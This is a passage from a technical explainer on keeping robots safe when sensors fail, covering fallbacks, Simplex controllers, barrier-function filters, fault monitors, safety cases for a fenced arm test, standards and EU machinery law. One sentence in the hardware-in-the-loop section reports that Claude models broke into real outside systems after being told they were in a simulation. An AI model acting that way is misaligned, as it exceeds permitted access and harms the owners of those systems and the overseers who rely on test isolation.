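| Walking robot | sitting or lying down | balance sensing, motor power, free space | it falls |

Even the arm should not always hold still. If it is pressing someone's hand against the table, it should back away, because holding still would keep up the pressure.

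A drone that loses its position readings can still stay level and descend, though the wind will carry it sideways. If it cut its motors at a height of 10 metres, it would hit the ground at 14 metres per second.

A car that loses its cameras at 25 metres per second can brake along the lane its cameras last detected. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 62.5 m, and a one-degree error in its heading leaves it 1.1 m off course. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, it stops in 156 m and the same error leaves it 2.7 m off course, probably in the next lane. Harder braking shortens the distance the car travels without cameras but makes a collision from behind more likely.

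Walking robots have the least time to respond to an alarm. A humanoid with its center of mass 0.9 m above the ground behaves roughly like a stick balanced on its end. Without control, a lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes 4NE1, an 80 kg humanoid made by Neura Robotics. The company's founder says it tries to recover its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, and collapses onto itself if it can't. This fallback depends on working joints and some sense of which way is down. A cage protects people without relying on either, and Agility keeps its robots inside one at a car-parts factory.

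### The standard for robots that balance

No published ISO standard covers this problem for industrial robots. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. The new standard is meant to fill this gap for robots that move on legs, on wheels or by other means.

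ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that the project was approved in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish the standard in about May 2028. The text was a working draft in June 2025 (ISO, 2025). By June 2026 it had reached the next stage, a committee draft, which ISO listed as under review. Its requirements can still change, so manufacturers cannot yet certify robots against it. It covers only industrial settings, not humanoids in homes.

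China has moved faster on technical requirements. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require the robot to update its own body state at least 200 times a second. The speed limit does little to reduce the danger from falls. An 80 kg robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has 10 joules of kinetic energy, but if it topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 630 joules.

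### The Simplex arrangement

A capable controller is often too complicated to verify. The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs it with a simple controller that engineers can verify. At every check, the software goes through these steps:

1. The capable controller, for example a VLA model, proposes a command.
2. The switching rule predicts where that command could take the robot before the next check.
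3. If the simple controller could still bring the robot to a safe state from there, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and brings the robot to the safe state.

The rule has to switch while recovery is still possible. Take a mobile robot that approaches a wall at speed v, brakes at rate a, and needs a time τ for the next check and its response. If the capable controller doesn't accelerate in that time, it may keep control as long as:

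distance to the wall > vτ + v² / (2a)

At 2 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s² and a τ of 0.1 s, this distance is 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m. If the position may be wrong by 0.5 m and the speed by 0.2 m/s, the calculation has to use a speed of 2.2 m/s and add 0.5 m, which increases the distance to 0.22 + 1.21 + 0.5 = 1.93 m.

The switching rule therefore needs to know a good deal about the state:

- the distance to the hazard, and the largest error in that distance
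- the robot's speed, and the largest error in it
- how hard the robot can brake with its present load and on its present floor
- the time until the next check, including delays
- whether the sensors and motors that the simple controller uses are working

Simplex protects against a bad decision by the capable controller, but on a robot with few sensors, both controllers and the switching rule often share one state estimate. If a frozen camera keeps showing the wall 3 m away, the rule never switches to the simple controller. The robot also needs a fault monitor that can trigger the switch separately, and a simple controller that can work without the camera.

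For complicated robots, engineers may be unable to write a formula for the states from which the robot can recover. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, used a simulation instead. Their robot was a modified Segway, which has to lean back before it can brake. The software simulated one second of motion from the current state under a simple balancing controller. It classified the state as recoverable if the simulated Segway stayed within the position limit and ended in a small set of states where the balancing controller was known to keep it upright.

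### Safety filters and measurement error

Simplex replaces the capable controller's command completely. A safety filter changes it only as much as necessary, often with the help of a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter lets h shrink only at a limited rate:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how boldly the robot may approach the limit. Suppose a cart must not go beyond 2 m, as in the Segway experiment, and the controller commands its speed v directly. With h = 2 − x, the condition becomes:

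v ≤ α(2 − x)

If α is 1 per second, the cart may travel at up to 1 metre per second at the 1 m position, but only up to 0.2 metres per second at 1.8 m. The filter passes any slower command unchanged.

Now suppose the cart's estimated position is 0.4 m too low. The filter stops it when the estimate reaches 2 m, but it is really at 2.4 m. To prevent this, the filter has to allow for the largest possible error ε:

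v ≤ α(2 − estimated x − ε)

With an ε of 0.4 m, the cart stops when its estimated position is 1.6 m, so its true position is at most 2 m. This margin reduces the space the cart can use. If the error goes the other way, the cart stops at a true position of 1.2 m, 0.8 m earlier than necessary.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced this kind of allowance for more general robots. If the effect of a command depends on the robot's state, the allowance also grows with the size of the command. Cosner and colleagues tried the method on their Segway, which drove at 1 metre per second and used a camera to estimate its position. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the 2 m limit, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With an allowance for 0.4 m of error, both stayed within the limit.

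The guarantee depends on the 0.4 m error bound, which the researchers chose from recordings of a working camera. A frozen image can produce an error of any size. The filter handles the ordinary inaccuracy of a working sensor, but a monitor still has to detect when the sensor fails.

Allowing too much room for error in the robot's estimated position also causes problems. Some filters look for one command that is safe for every position the robot might be in. If an obstacle might be slightly to the left or right, no steering command suits both cases, and the robot wavers in front of it. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise. Its filter assumes the worst position when predicting how the danger will develop by itself, but uses the estimated position to judge which way to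 steer. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a small neural network, which the researchers then fine-tune in simulation to leave no more room than necessary.

In 1,000 simulated flights with large estimation errors, a quadrotor violated its limits 17.7% of the time with an ordinary filter and never with either new version. The learned version took 0.57 milliseconds per step, compared with 45 milliseconds for one of the filters that compute a command safe for all positions. However, the learned version has no formal guarantee.

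The researchers also tested the learned version of the filter on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to pass two obstacles using only its own motion sensing. In earlier runs, the robot had underestimated the distance it travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. It avoided the obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with the ordinary filter and in all 10 with the learned one. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would happen with the ordinary one about 10% of the time, so the trials alone are modest evidence that the learned filter is safer. The researchers had measured the drift beforehand and set the filter's allowance to cover it as it grew, but no such measurement would be available for an unexpected fault.

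### How long a robot can continue without position readings

A robot that loses its position readings can keep estimating its position from the last known one and its own movement, which is called dead reckoning. With an accelerometer, the software adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. A constant bias b therefore causes errors that grow with time t:

speed error = bt

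position error = ½bt²

An error of 0.3 degrees in the robot's estimated tilt is enough to produce an acceleration bias of 0.05 metres per second squared. After 10 seconds, the estimated speed is off by 0.5 metres per second and the estimated position by 2.5 metres. After 20 seconds, the position is off by 10 metres.

If the robot can tolerate a position error E, the formula gives a time limit:

t = √(2E / b)

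If the estimate is exact when the readings stop, its position error reaches half a metre after 4.5 seconds. The real limit is shorter because the estimate already has some error by then. With an initial position error of 0.1 metres and an initial speed error of 0.05 metres per second, the total position error reaches half a metre after 3.1 seconds.

The robot has to be at rest by then. If it takes 0.5 seconds to detect the loss and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it has 2.6 seconds left to brake, so it must not be travelling faster than 2.6 metres per second when the readings stop. A fault can come at any moment, so this speed limit applies throughout normal operation. A drone can't rely on a speed limit like this, because it still has to descend. If it is 10 metres up and descends at 1 metre per second, it needs 10 seconds to land and touches down with a sideways speed error of 0.5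 metres per second, the most that Ingenuity's legs were designed for.

An accelerometer's error depends only on time, so slowing down does not reduce it. For a robot that counts wheel turns or steps, the error depends mainly on distance. At the Go2's error rate of 18% of distance travelled, half a metre of error builds up over 2.8 metres. That takes 2.8 seconds at 1 metre per second but 11 seconds at a quarter of that speed, so slowing down gives this robot more time. In both cases, a safety filter can use the growing error as its ε, which makes the robot keep further from obstacles the longer it goes without a position reading.

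These limits cover only the robot's own position. Dead reckoning gives no information about anything else that moves, and a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers half a metre in a third of a second. A robot working near people should therefore start its fallback as soon as it can no longer detect them. Retraining with blacked-out images helped π0.5 finish tasks without its scene camera, but a robot retrained this way should still start its fallback at once.

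### A racing car with three modes

*Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a driverless racing car that reached about 256 km/h on a track in Abu Dhabi. The car gets its position from satellites and lidar, and its motion from an inertial sensor, the wheels and a separate speed sensor. The monitor sets one of three modes. In normal mode, it does not interfere. In degraded mode, the car drives more slowly and within tighter limits. In an emergency stop, the car brakes at once and keeps its heading as far as possible.

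| Check | Degraded mode | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | separate speed sensor lost | inertial sensor lost, wheel speeds lost, or both position sources lost |
| Conflicting speeds | none | separate speed sensor differs too much from the wheels or from the estimate |
| Residuals | any residual above a lower limit | speed sensor's residual above a higher limit, or those of satellites and lidar both above it |

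If the checks give different answers, the car follows the most cautious one. It can keep driving if it loses one position source, because the other serves as a backup. It only slows down if the speed sensor is missing, but stops if the sensor's readings are contradictory. The stricter response is reasonable because a wrong reading may already have corrupted the estimate.

To avoid stopping the car for a single odd reading, the monitor reacts to a conflict or a large residual only when it appears in more than a set share of recent readings. This delays its reaction. If the monitor checked 20 readings taken over 0.2 seconds and required more than half to be bad, it would need at least 11 bad readings, and at top speed the car covers 8 m in that time.

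The limit for conflicting speeds is also hard to set. The tyres slip by up to about 10% in hard driving, so at top speed the wheel speed could differ from the true speed by 7 metres per second without any fault. A lower limit risks false stops, while a higher one lets sizeable errors through.

The emergency stop itself needs few sensors, at least on a straight. At an average of 2 g, the car stops from top speed in 3.6 seconds and 129 m. In that time, an accelerometer bias of 0.05 metres per second squared adds only 0.3 m of position error, but a heading error of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) would move the car 1.3 m sideways. In a bend, a car that keeps its heading runs off the track, and if the inertial sensor has failed, the car also lacks the best measurement of its heading. Shan and colleagues' account of the monitor gives no figures for how often it intervened or how many of its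 stops were false.

### Recovering from a failed grasp

A robot doesn't need to stop if it can safely try again. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a recovery system to a VLA model without retraining it. A probe estimates object positions from the model's activations, and a set of rules compares those positions with the gripper's movement. A grasp has failed if the fingers close completely, because they have missed the object, or if the gripper rises but the object's estimated position does not.

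After a first failure, the system pushes the hand back and lets the model try again. If the hand fails again in the same place, the system treats this as a sign that the model is repeating a memorized movement, draws a sphere around that place, and uses a barrier function to steer the hand around it. The barrier function is off while the robot grasps or carries something.

On LIBERO-plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the scene, camera and robot, ProbeAct raised the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gains came when the robot started from an unusual position (31.9% to 40.3%) or the camera had moved (56.4% to 63.8%). With image noise, success rose by only one percentage point.

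This works at all because of the grounding gap, meaning that the network contains information it does not use. In failed episodes, the model closed the gripper on average 35 cm from the object, while the probe's estimate of the object's position was off by only 10 to 12 cm, which is still a large error for picking up a cup.

In one group of 2,591 tasks, the model succeeded with ProbeAct in 151 that it had failed alone. It succeeded both with and without ProbeAct in 1,643 tasks and failed both ways in 724, which leaves 73 unaccounted for. If the model failed those 73 only when using ProbeAct, the net gain in this group would be 78 tasks.

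ProbeAct helps a robot recover from bad movements but does little about bad sensors, because its probe depends on the same camera as the model. If the image freezes just before the arm lifts a cup, the hand rises but the cup's estimated position stays the same, so the rules classify the grasp as failed even though the hand is holding the cup. Only the check on the fingers is independent of the camera. All the tests were in simulation, where finger positions aren't affected by the noise and friction of a real gripper.

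### False stops and ignored alarms

Every fallback causes some loss, even after a false alarm. If a stop causes a loss C and continuing with a real fault causes a loss H, stopping is worthwhile on average when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds C / H. In the earlier example, 27% of alarms were real, so stopping is worthwhile if it prevents a loss at least 3.7 times as large as the one it causes. An arm that pauses for ten seconds easily meets this condition. A humanoid that can stop only by falling over may not, in which case it needs a more reliable alarm or a milder first response, such as slowing down and looking again.

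False stops also change how operators behave. If operators come to act on only 27% of alarms, matching the share that are real, they would act on about five of the 18 real alarms in the example. A detector that finds 90% of failures would then prevent fewer than a quarter of them. Operators may also raise the alarm threshold or switch the monitor off.

It therefore makes sense to leave urgent responses to automatic protection and send people only the alarms that need their judgement. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a handover to a person include the robot's current state and task, the hazard, the available actions and the time left to respond.

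### When to resume

A robot should resume normal operation only after its readings have stayed normal for a set period and the sensor has passed a check against something independent, such as the marker glued to the table. A loose cable can work again for a minute and then fail at a worse moment, and a robot that resumes each time readings return to normal will keep switching between modes.

The robot also has to observe the scene again and plan a new movement instead of finishing the old one, because someone may have moved the cup while the arm was holding still. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the robot should be allowed to act again only once the problem is resolved, which may require recalibration, a new part or an inspection by a person.

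Automatic retries need a limit. If each attempt has a 5% chance of knocking something over, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once. Repeated failures are also evidence that the robot has misjudged the cause.

Designers can test a robot's fallback before they rely on it. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose judging a robot's ability to recover by deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection, and measuring how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes. Designers can then compare that time with how long dead reckoning keeps the robot's position estimate accurate enough to use. For example, a fallback that takes five seconds is too slow if the estimate is good for only three.

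## The safety case for a first test on hardware

Testing a fallback on a real arm means creating the faults that make the arm dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control and damaged equipment during testing in July 2025. Before switching on the arm for a fallback test, someone has to decide that its safeguards are good enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

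### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the arm cannot press on a hand with more than 140 newtons". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as force gauge readings at 20 points on the table. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the 20 points include those where the arm can press hardest.

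A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein built a method of writing safety cases around defeaters, and they point out that a defeater can apply to any part of the case. For the force claim, someone may have measured 160 newtons in another pose, which contradicts the claim. The gauge may have been out of calibration, which makes the evidence unreliable. Or the team may have measured only slow pressing. A moving arm hits harder, so even correct readings would not establish the claim. The team can answer a defeater with more evidence, a change to the robot or a weaker claim. If none of these works, the team has to list the defeater in the case as a risk that a named person has accepted.

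Strong evidence on one point does not make up for missing evidence on another. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim should count as no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. In one example, a complete record of contact forces cannot support a claim about safe contact because the calibration file is missing.

### Why a first test needs a narrower case

For a supervised first test, the team needs to show only that one arm, in one fenced cell, will not seriously hurt anyone during a set number of runs. The arm may fail at its task in every run without weakening that claim. To deploy the arm in a kitchen, its maker would have to show that it is acceptably safe for years, around untrained people and objects not listed in advance.

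A first test also involves far less exposure than deployment. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 hours. Fifty one-minute runs would have about a 0.08% chance of encountering it, while 100 arms each working 2,000 hours a year would encounter it about 200 times a year. Low exposure alone does not justify the test, because a newly built system often has wiring and configuration errors that cause faults far more often.

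The same reasoning applies to road tests of driverless cars. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk argued in 2019 that the safety of these tests depends on whether the human safety driver can take over in time, so the safety case should focus on the driver. For the arm, most of the safety case concerns physical limits and the stop circuit, which work the same however well the VLA model performs.

A narrow safety case is valid only for the set-up it describes. If the team installs a new version of the model, a heavier gripper or a faster motor supply, it has to check which claims still hold. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as something to re-establish throughout a robot's life rather than certify once.

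### A worked case for the arm

Suppose a team wants to test the cup-grasping arm with one camera unavailable or lying, meaning that the camera is off, frozen, late or wrongly aligned. The arm has to pick up an empty plastic cup. A chest-high fence stands just beyond the reach of the outstretched arm, so the arm cannot touch anyone outside, but an operator could still lean over and put a hand on the table. The case makes six claims:

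1. Physical limits on force, speed and reach bound the harm even if every reading is false.
2. Each listed sensor fault is harmless, or the monitor detects it in time.
3. The emergency stop shares no sensor, computer or power supply with the policy.
4. The fallback works without the lost channel.
5. An independent instrument records what really happens.
6. The team has fixed the conditions for stopping the test in advance.

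### Limits that need no readings

The first claim requires limits in the hardware, because the controller's software computes speed from the encoders and a false encoder reading defeats a speed limit set in software. A motor's top speed depends on its supply voltage, and its torque depends on the current, so a weaker power supply restricts both. Mechanical stops at the joints restrict reach.

The team chooses 0.25 metres per second as the greatest speed of the hand, which is also the limit in the robot standard ISO 10218 for manual operation at reduced speed. Several joints can add to the speed of the hand. If three joints at 0.85, 0.5 and 0.2 m from the hand all turn the same way at a rate ω, in radians per second, then:

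hand speed = (0.85 + 0.5 + 0.2) × ω = 1.55 ω

Each joint must therefore stay below 0.16 radians (about 9 degrees) per second. Considering only the shoulder would give a limit of 0.29 radians per second, at which the hand could reach 0.46 metres per second.

Gravity complicates the force limit. Suppose the weight of the outstretched arm produces a torque of 24 newton metres about the shoulder. The motor needs at least that much to hold the arm up, so the team limits it to 30. When the arm presses down, gravity adds to the motor's torque. On a hand trapped against the table 0.6 m from the shoulder, the force is:

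(30 + 24) / 0.6 = 90 newtons

The specification ISO/TS 15066, which ISO merged into ISO 10218 in 2025, limits the force on a trapped hand to 140 newtons and the force on the face to 65 newtons. The arm's force is below the hand limit but above the face limit, so the fence has to keep heads out. At 0.2 m from the shoulder, the force would be 270 newtons, which is also above the hand limit, so the team has to cover the gap near the base as well.

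To gather evidence for this claim, the team commands full power at every joint of the arm, in the worst combinations it can find, with nobody inside the fence. It measures the force with gauges and the speed with an outside camera. The measurements need to cover both slow pressing and impacts.

One defeater is that even gentle movements can do harm. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes hazards that depend on the meaning of a situation, such as a blanket left on a space heater, which no limit on force or collisions would prevent. A slow, weak arm can still tip hot coffee over someone. A first test can easily address this by using an empty cup and keeping anything hot, sharp, fragile or poisonous off the table. The defeater would be much harder to answer in a kitchen.

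### Faults, and how far the hand travels

For the second claim, the team goes through the arm part by part and lists how each sensor, mounting and data link could go wrong. Whether detection comes in time depends on how far the hand moves first. Suppose the software needs 0.05 seconds to respond to an alarm and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.1 seconds. At 0.25 metres per second, if detection takes t seconds:

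travel = 0.25 × (t + 0.05) + ½ × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25 t + 0.025 metres

| Fault | What detects it | Hand's travel before the arm stops |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | brightness check on one image (0.03 s) | 3.3 cm |
| No images | heartbeat check (0.1 s) | 5 cm |
| Frozen image | three exact repeats (0.1 s) | 5 cm |
| Scene camera misaligned before the run | marker glued to the table | none, because the run does not start |
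| Scene camera slips during the run | the same marker, once the arm no longer hides it | not bounded |
| Shoulder encoder wrong before the run | moving the hand to a fixed pin on the table | none, because the run does not start |
| Shoulder encoder goes wrong while the scene camera is off | nothing reliable | not bounded |

For the rows with 5 cm, everything within 5 cm of the hand's path must be something the arm may touch. A tenth of a second is quick enough for a frozen image, because in Suh and colleagues' experiments the arm's commands stayed close to normal for the first 20 steps, or about one second.

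The safety case cannot claim that the fault in the last row would be detected, because only the scene camera can reveal a wrong shoulder angle during a run. The arm may still grasp the cup, but the software would have the wrong position for the table's edge. This fault is acceptable only because of the hardware limits, as is a camera that slips while the arm covers the marker. The "not bounded" entries show which faults depend entirely on the first claim.

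The evidence is a set of detection times, measured after the team deliberately introduces faults. Where the team introduces a fault determines which parts of the system the test covers. If the test software replaces the image just before the monitor reads it, the test skips the camera, its cable and its driver.

One defeater is that the check for exact repeats may miss a frozen image if the camera link compresses the video, because the decompressed copies may differ slightly. A small lamp that blinks in an irregular pattern within the camera's view would solve this, because a frozen image would not show the lamp blinking.

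### Stopping and holding still

The third claim is that the operator can stop the arm with a red button even if the policy's computer has failed. The button is wired to a relay that cuts the motors' power. Springs then press the brakes onto the joints, so the arm also stops if the power fails. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI systems that act on the world, also calls for emergency stops that are independent of the model. The evidence is a wiring diagram that someone has traced by hand, and trials in which the policy's computer is frozen, disconnected or switched off when the operator presses the button.

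A short delay between the motors losing power and the brakes gripping is a defeater. In 0.05 seconds of free fall, an object drops 1.2 cm and reaches 0.5 metres per second, twice the speed limit in the first claim. Friction in the gears will slow the arm's fall, but the team has to measure the drop with the arm outstretched and holding its heaviest load.

The emergency stop button also depends on a person to press it. If the operator takes one second to react, the robot's hand travels more than 25 cm in that time, too far to protect someone's fingers. The button can end a dangerous situation but rarely prevents the first contact. The European Union's Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup for other safeguards, not a substitute.

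The fallback in the fourth claim is to hold still, which requires the encoders but no camera. The team can test it by unplugging each camera while the arm approaches, grasps, lifts and releases the cup. If an encoder fails, the arm cannot hold its position reliably, so the fallback for that fault is the brakes.

One possible defeater is that the camera driver, the monitor and the fallback share a computer. If the camera disconnects, its driver may crash and freeze that computer, which would disable the fallback even though it doesn't use the camera. A separate small computer can guard against this by applying the brakes whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the main one.

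### Recording the truth and ending the test

If the arm's own sensors give false readings, its logs will be false too, and a failed run can look successful. The fifth claim therefore requires outside cameras to track the hand and the cup, and a force plate under the table because the arm has no force sensor. None of these instruments may send data to the policy. As evidence, the team checks them against a steel rule and known weights before and after the test.

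Calibrating the outside cameras with the scene camera would defeat this claim, because they would share its error. Zhu and Cai warn of this kind of failure in laboratories, where a sensor can give a plausible reading after a calibration fault. Unsynchronized clocks also cause errors. If the recordings are one frame apart at 30 frames per second, a hand moving at full speed appears up to 0.8 cm from its true position.

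For the sixth claim, the team writes down before the first run what will end the test. Its list might be:

- the force plate registers more than 90 newtons
- the hand travels more than 5 cm after a fault that the table lists as detectable within that distance
- the monitor misses such a fault altogether
- an outside instrument stops recording
- anyone reaches over the fence while the motors have power

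The evidence is a dated document and a record of every stop. The most likely defeater is that someone finds a loose cable after a bad run, decides that the run does not count and carries on. The document should therefore name someone outside the team as the only person who can restart the test, and the list of faults should include loose cables.

Of the six claims, the one that the hardware limits hold matters most. If it is true, an error in the other claims will probably lead to nothing worse than a broken cup, some lost data or a bruise. Otherwise, the remaining protection depends on somebody having listed the fault that occurs. A team with little time should spend most of it on the force and speed measurements.

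### From recorded data to injected faults

Most of the evidence for the safety case can come from tests in which the arm cannot hurt anyone. Each stage of testing should provide evidence that the cheaper stage before it could not.

| Stage | What the team must show before moving on | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The monitor finds each detectable fault within its time limit and rarely raises an alarm on normal recordings | How the arm's movements change the next image |
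| Simulation | With faults at every phase of the task, the fallback brings the arm to rest without exceeding the planned limits | Real friction, contact and timing |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real computers, cables and stop circuit meet the time limits, even when one computer freezes | How the complete arm behaves on a real table |
| Restrained or low-power trials | Worst-case commands stay within the limits on force, speed and reach | How the policy behaves with faulty sensors on the real arm |
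| Supervised trials with fault injection | The measured travel and forces match the case, and no stop condition occurs | Rare faults, new objects and untrained people |

Recorded data are useful for testing monitors because a team can replay the same hour with many different faults. They cannot show what an arm would do next after a fault misleads its policy, because the recorded images stay the same whatever the policy commands. In a simulator, the images respond to those commands, but other aspects of real hardware are missing. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical policy that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator had an idealized gripper and a perfectly regular clock. A team needs separate evidence to determine how far simulated results carry over to hardware and how many trials each stage needs.

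In hardware-in-the-loop testing, real computers and devices exchange signals with a simulated environment. Singh and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot whose real gripper handles a contained load in a guarded cell, with a safety relay that trips if the contact exceeds a permitted limit. The policy's computer is close to real motors at this stage, so the team must ensure that commands meant for the simulator cannot reach them. The separation should be physical, such as an unplugged motor cable. It must not depend on the AI's belief that it is in a simulation, because Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four security incidents found that Claude models had broken into real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation, and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

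Zhu and Cai propose a similar sequence for physical systems in general, with four steps:

1. Test the policy on recorded or simulated data, including hostile and unfamiliar inputs.
2. Run hardware-in-the-loop trials with harmless materials, cautious limits and independent measurement.
3. Let experts supervise a limited procedure, with stop conditions registered in advance and enough repetitions to reveal ordinary failures.
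4. Introduce faults, conflicting sensors, poor calibration and recovery.

Only after the fourth step would they allow longer unattended operation, more kinds of devices or greater freedom.

Zhu and Cai's sequence agrees with the one in the table on most points, including independent measurement. The main difference is that they add faults to the hardware last, after the supervised trials. The advantage is that a team that has watched a hundred normal runs can tell which behaviour a fault caused. But a robot with few sensors may suffer a real fault during the third step, before anyone has seen how it reacts. It is safer to inject faults from the start in recordings and simulation, to test the stop circuit and fallback with real faults while the arm is still restrained, and to begin the supervised trials with a few normal runs before adding faults.

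The restrained stage should also be a separate stage. The review's sequence includes cautious limits in its second step, but only as a precaution. For the arm, the claim that the limits hold is the most important one in the safety case, so the team has to try to break them before relying on them.

### What the standards require

No single standard covers the whole safety case. Some documents set reliability targets for safety functions (those that protect people, such as stopping when a gate opens). Others describe how to argue that an autonomous system is safe.

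| Document | Relevance to sensors and safety functions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and robot cells: stops, speed and force limits, safeguards | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13849-1 | Reliability of the control circuits that carry out safety functions | 2023 edition |
| IEC 61508 | The same for electronic safety systems in general | 2010 edition in force, third edition near publication |
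| UL 4600 | Safety cases for products that operate without human supervision | Third edition, 2023 |
| AMLAS and SACE | Guidance on arguing the safety of learned components and whole autonomous systems | Free guidance from the University of York, not standards |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Legal requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

ISO 10218 lists the safety functions a robot needs and specifies how reliable each must be, using the performance levels of ISO 13849, which run from a to e. At level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. Nobody can currently show that a VLA model perceives a table that reliably, so in practice the learned policy stays outside the safety functions, and relays, brakes and certified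 scanners protect people.

ISO 13849 also sorts circuits into categories by structure. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which usually means two channels. The design must also score at least 65 of 100 points on a checklist of measures against common-cause failures. Using different technologies earns 20 points, so a design can pass without it. Two identical cameras could therefore meet the threshold even though the same fog would blind both.

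IEC 61508, from which many industry standards derive, uses four safety integrity levels instead of performance levels. Voting on parts 1 and 2 of a new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entries *IEC 61508-1 ED3* and *IEC 61508-2 ED3*. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds requirements on common-cause failures, on the diagnostic functions that detect faults within the safety system, and on how independent the people who check the system must be.

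UL 4600 comes closest to requiring a case like the one above. It sets no pass mark for performance but contains long lists of hazards and faults that a safety case must either address or give a reason for leaving out. AMLAS covers a machine-learning component in six stages, from safety requirements through training data to installation in the system. SACE covers the whole machine in its surroundings. One of its eight stages deals with what happens when the system leaves the conditions it was designed for, such as when a camera-guided robot meets darkness or glare.

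### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, which still applies until 20 January 2027. Several of its requirements bear directly on the arm:

- A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Losing power or a network connection must not cause one either, and the machine must not drop what it holds.
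- If one component of a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.
- The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine.
- A machine that learns must not act outside its defined task and space, and learning must not change its safety settings in a dangerous way.

The third requirement would be hard for a camera to meet. If a camera keeps people away from the arm, the arm has to stop when the image freezes, so the device needs a reliable check for frozen images. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an outside body must also assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned networks out of safety functions.

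The regulation exempts machines built specially for research and for temporary use in laboratories. A home-made test arm may be exempt, but an employer still has duties to the people who work beside it.

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, complained that the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules overlapped confusingly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Under the Omnibus, an AI system fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This includes a network that stops a robot's arm when it sees a hand, but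 not one that picks up cups.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety components in machines without binding rules on matters such as data quality until 2028. Manufacturers may follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the article argues that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full. Both are right, because a frozen camera that disables a protective device would break the machinery rules from January 2027, whereas the missing rules would matter for a problem like a person detector trained on too few pictures of people in dark clothing.

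Liability law is another reason to keep written records. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that extends strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, to software and AI. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) advises robot makers to record hazard analyses and safety trade-offs as they make them.

### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

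On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's recent safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. It left about 40% of the identified hazards open, and its assessment of the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was wrong.

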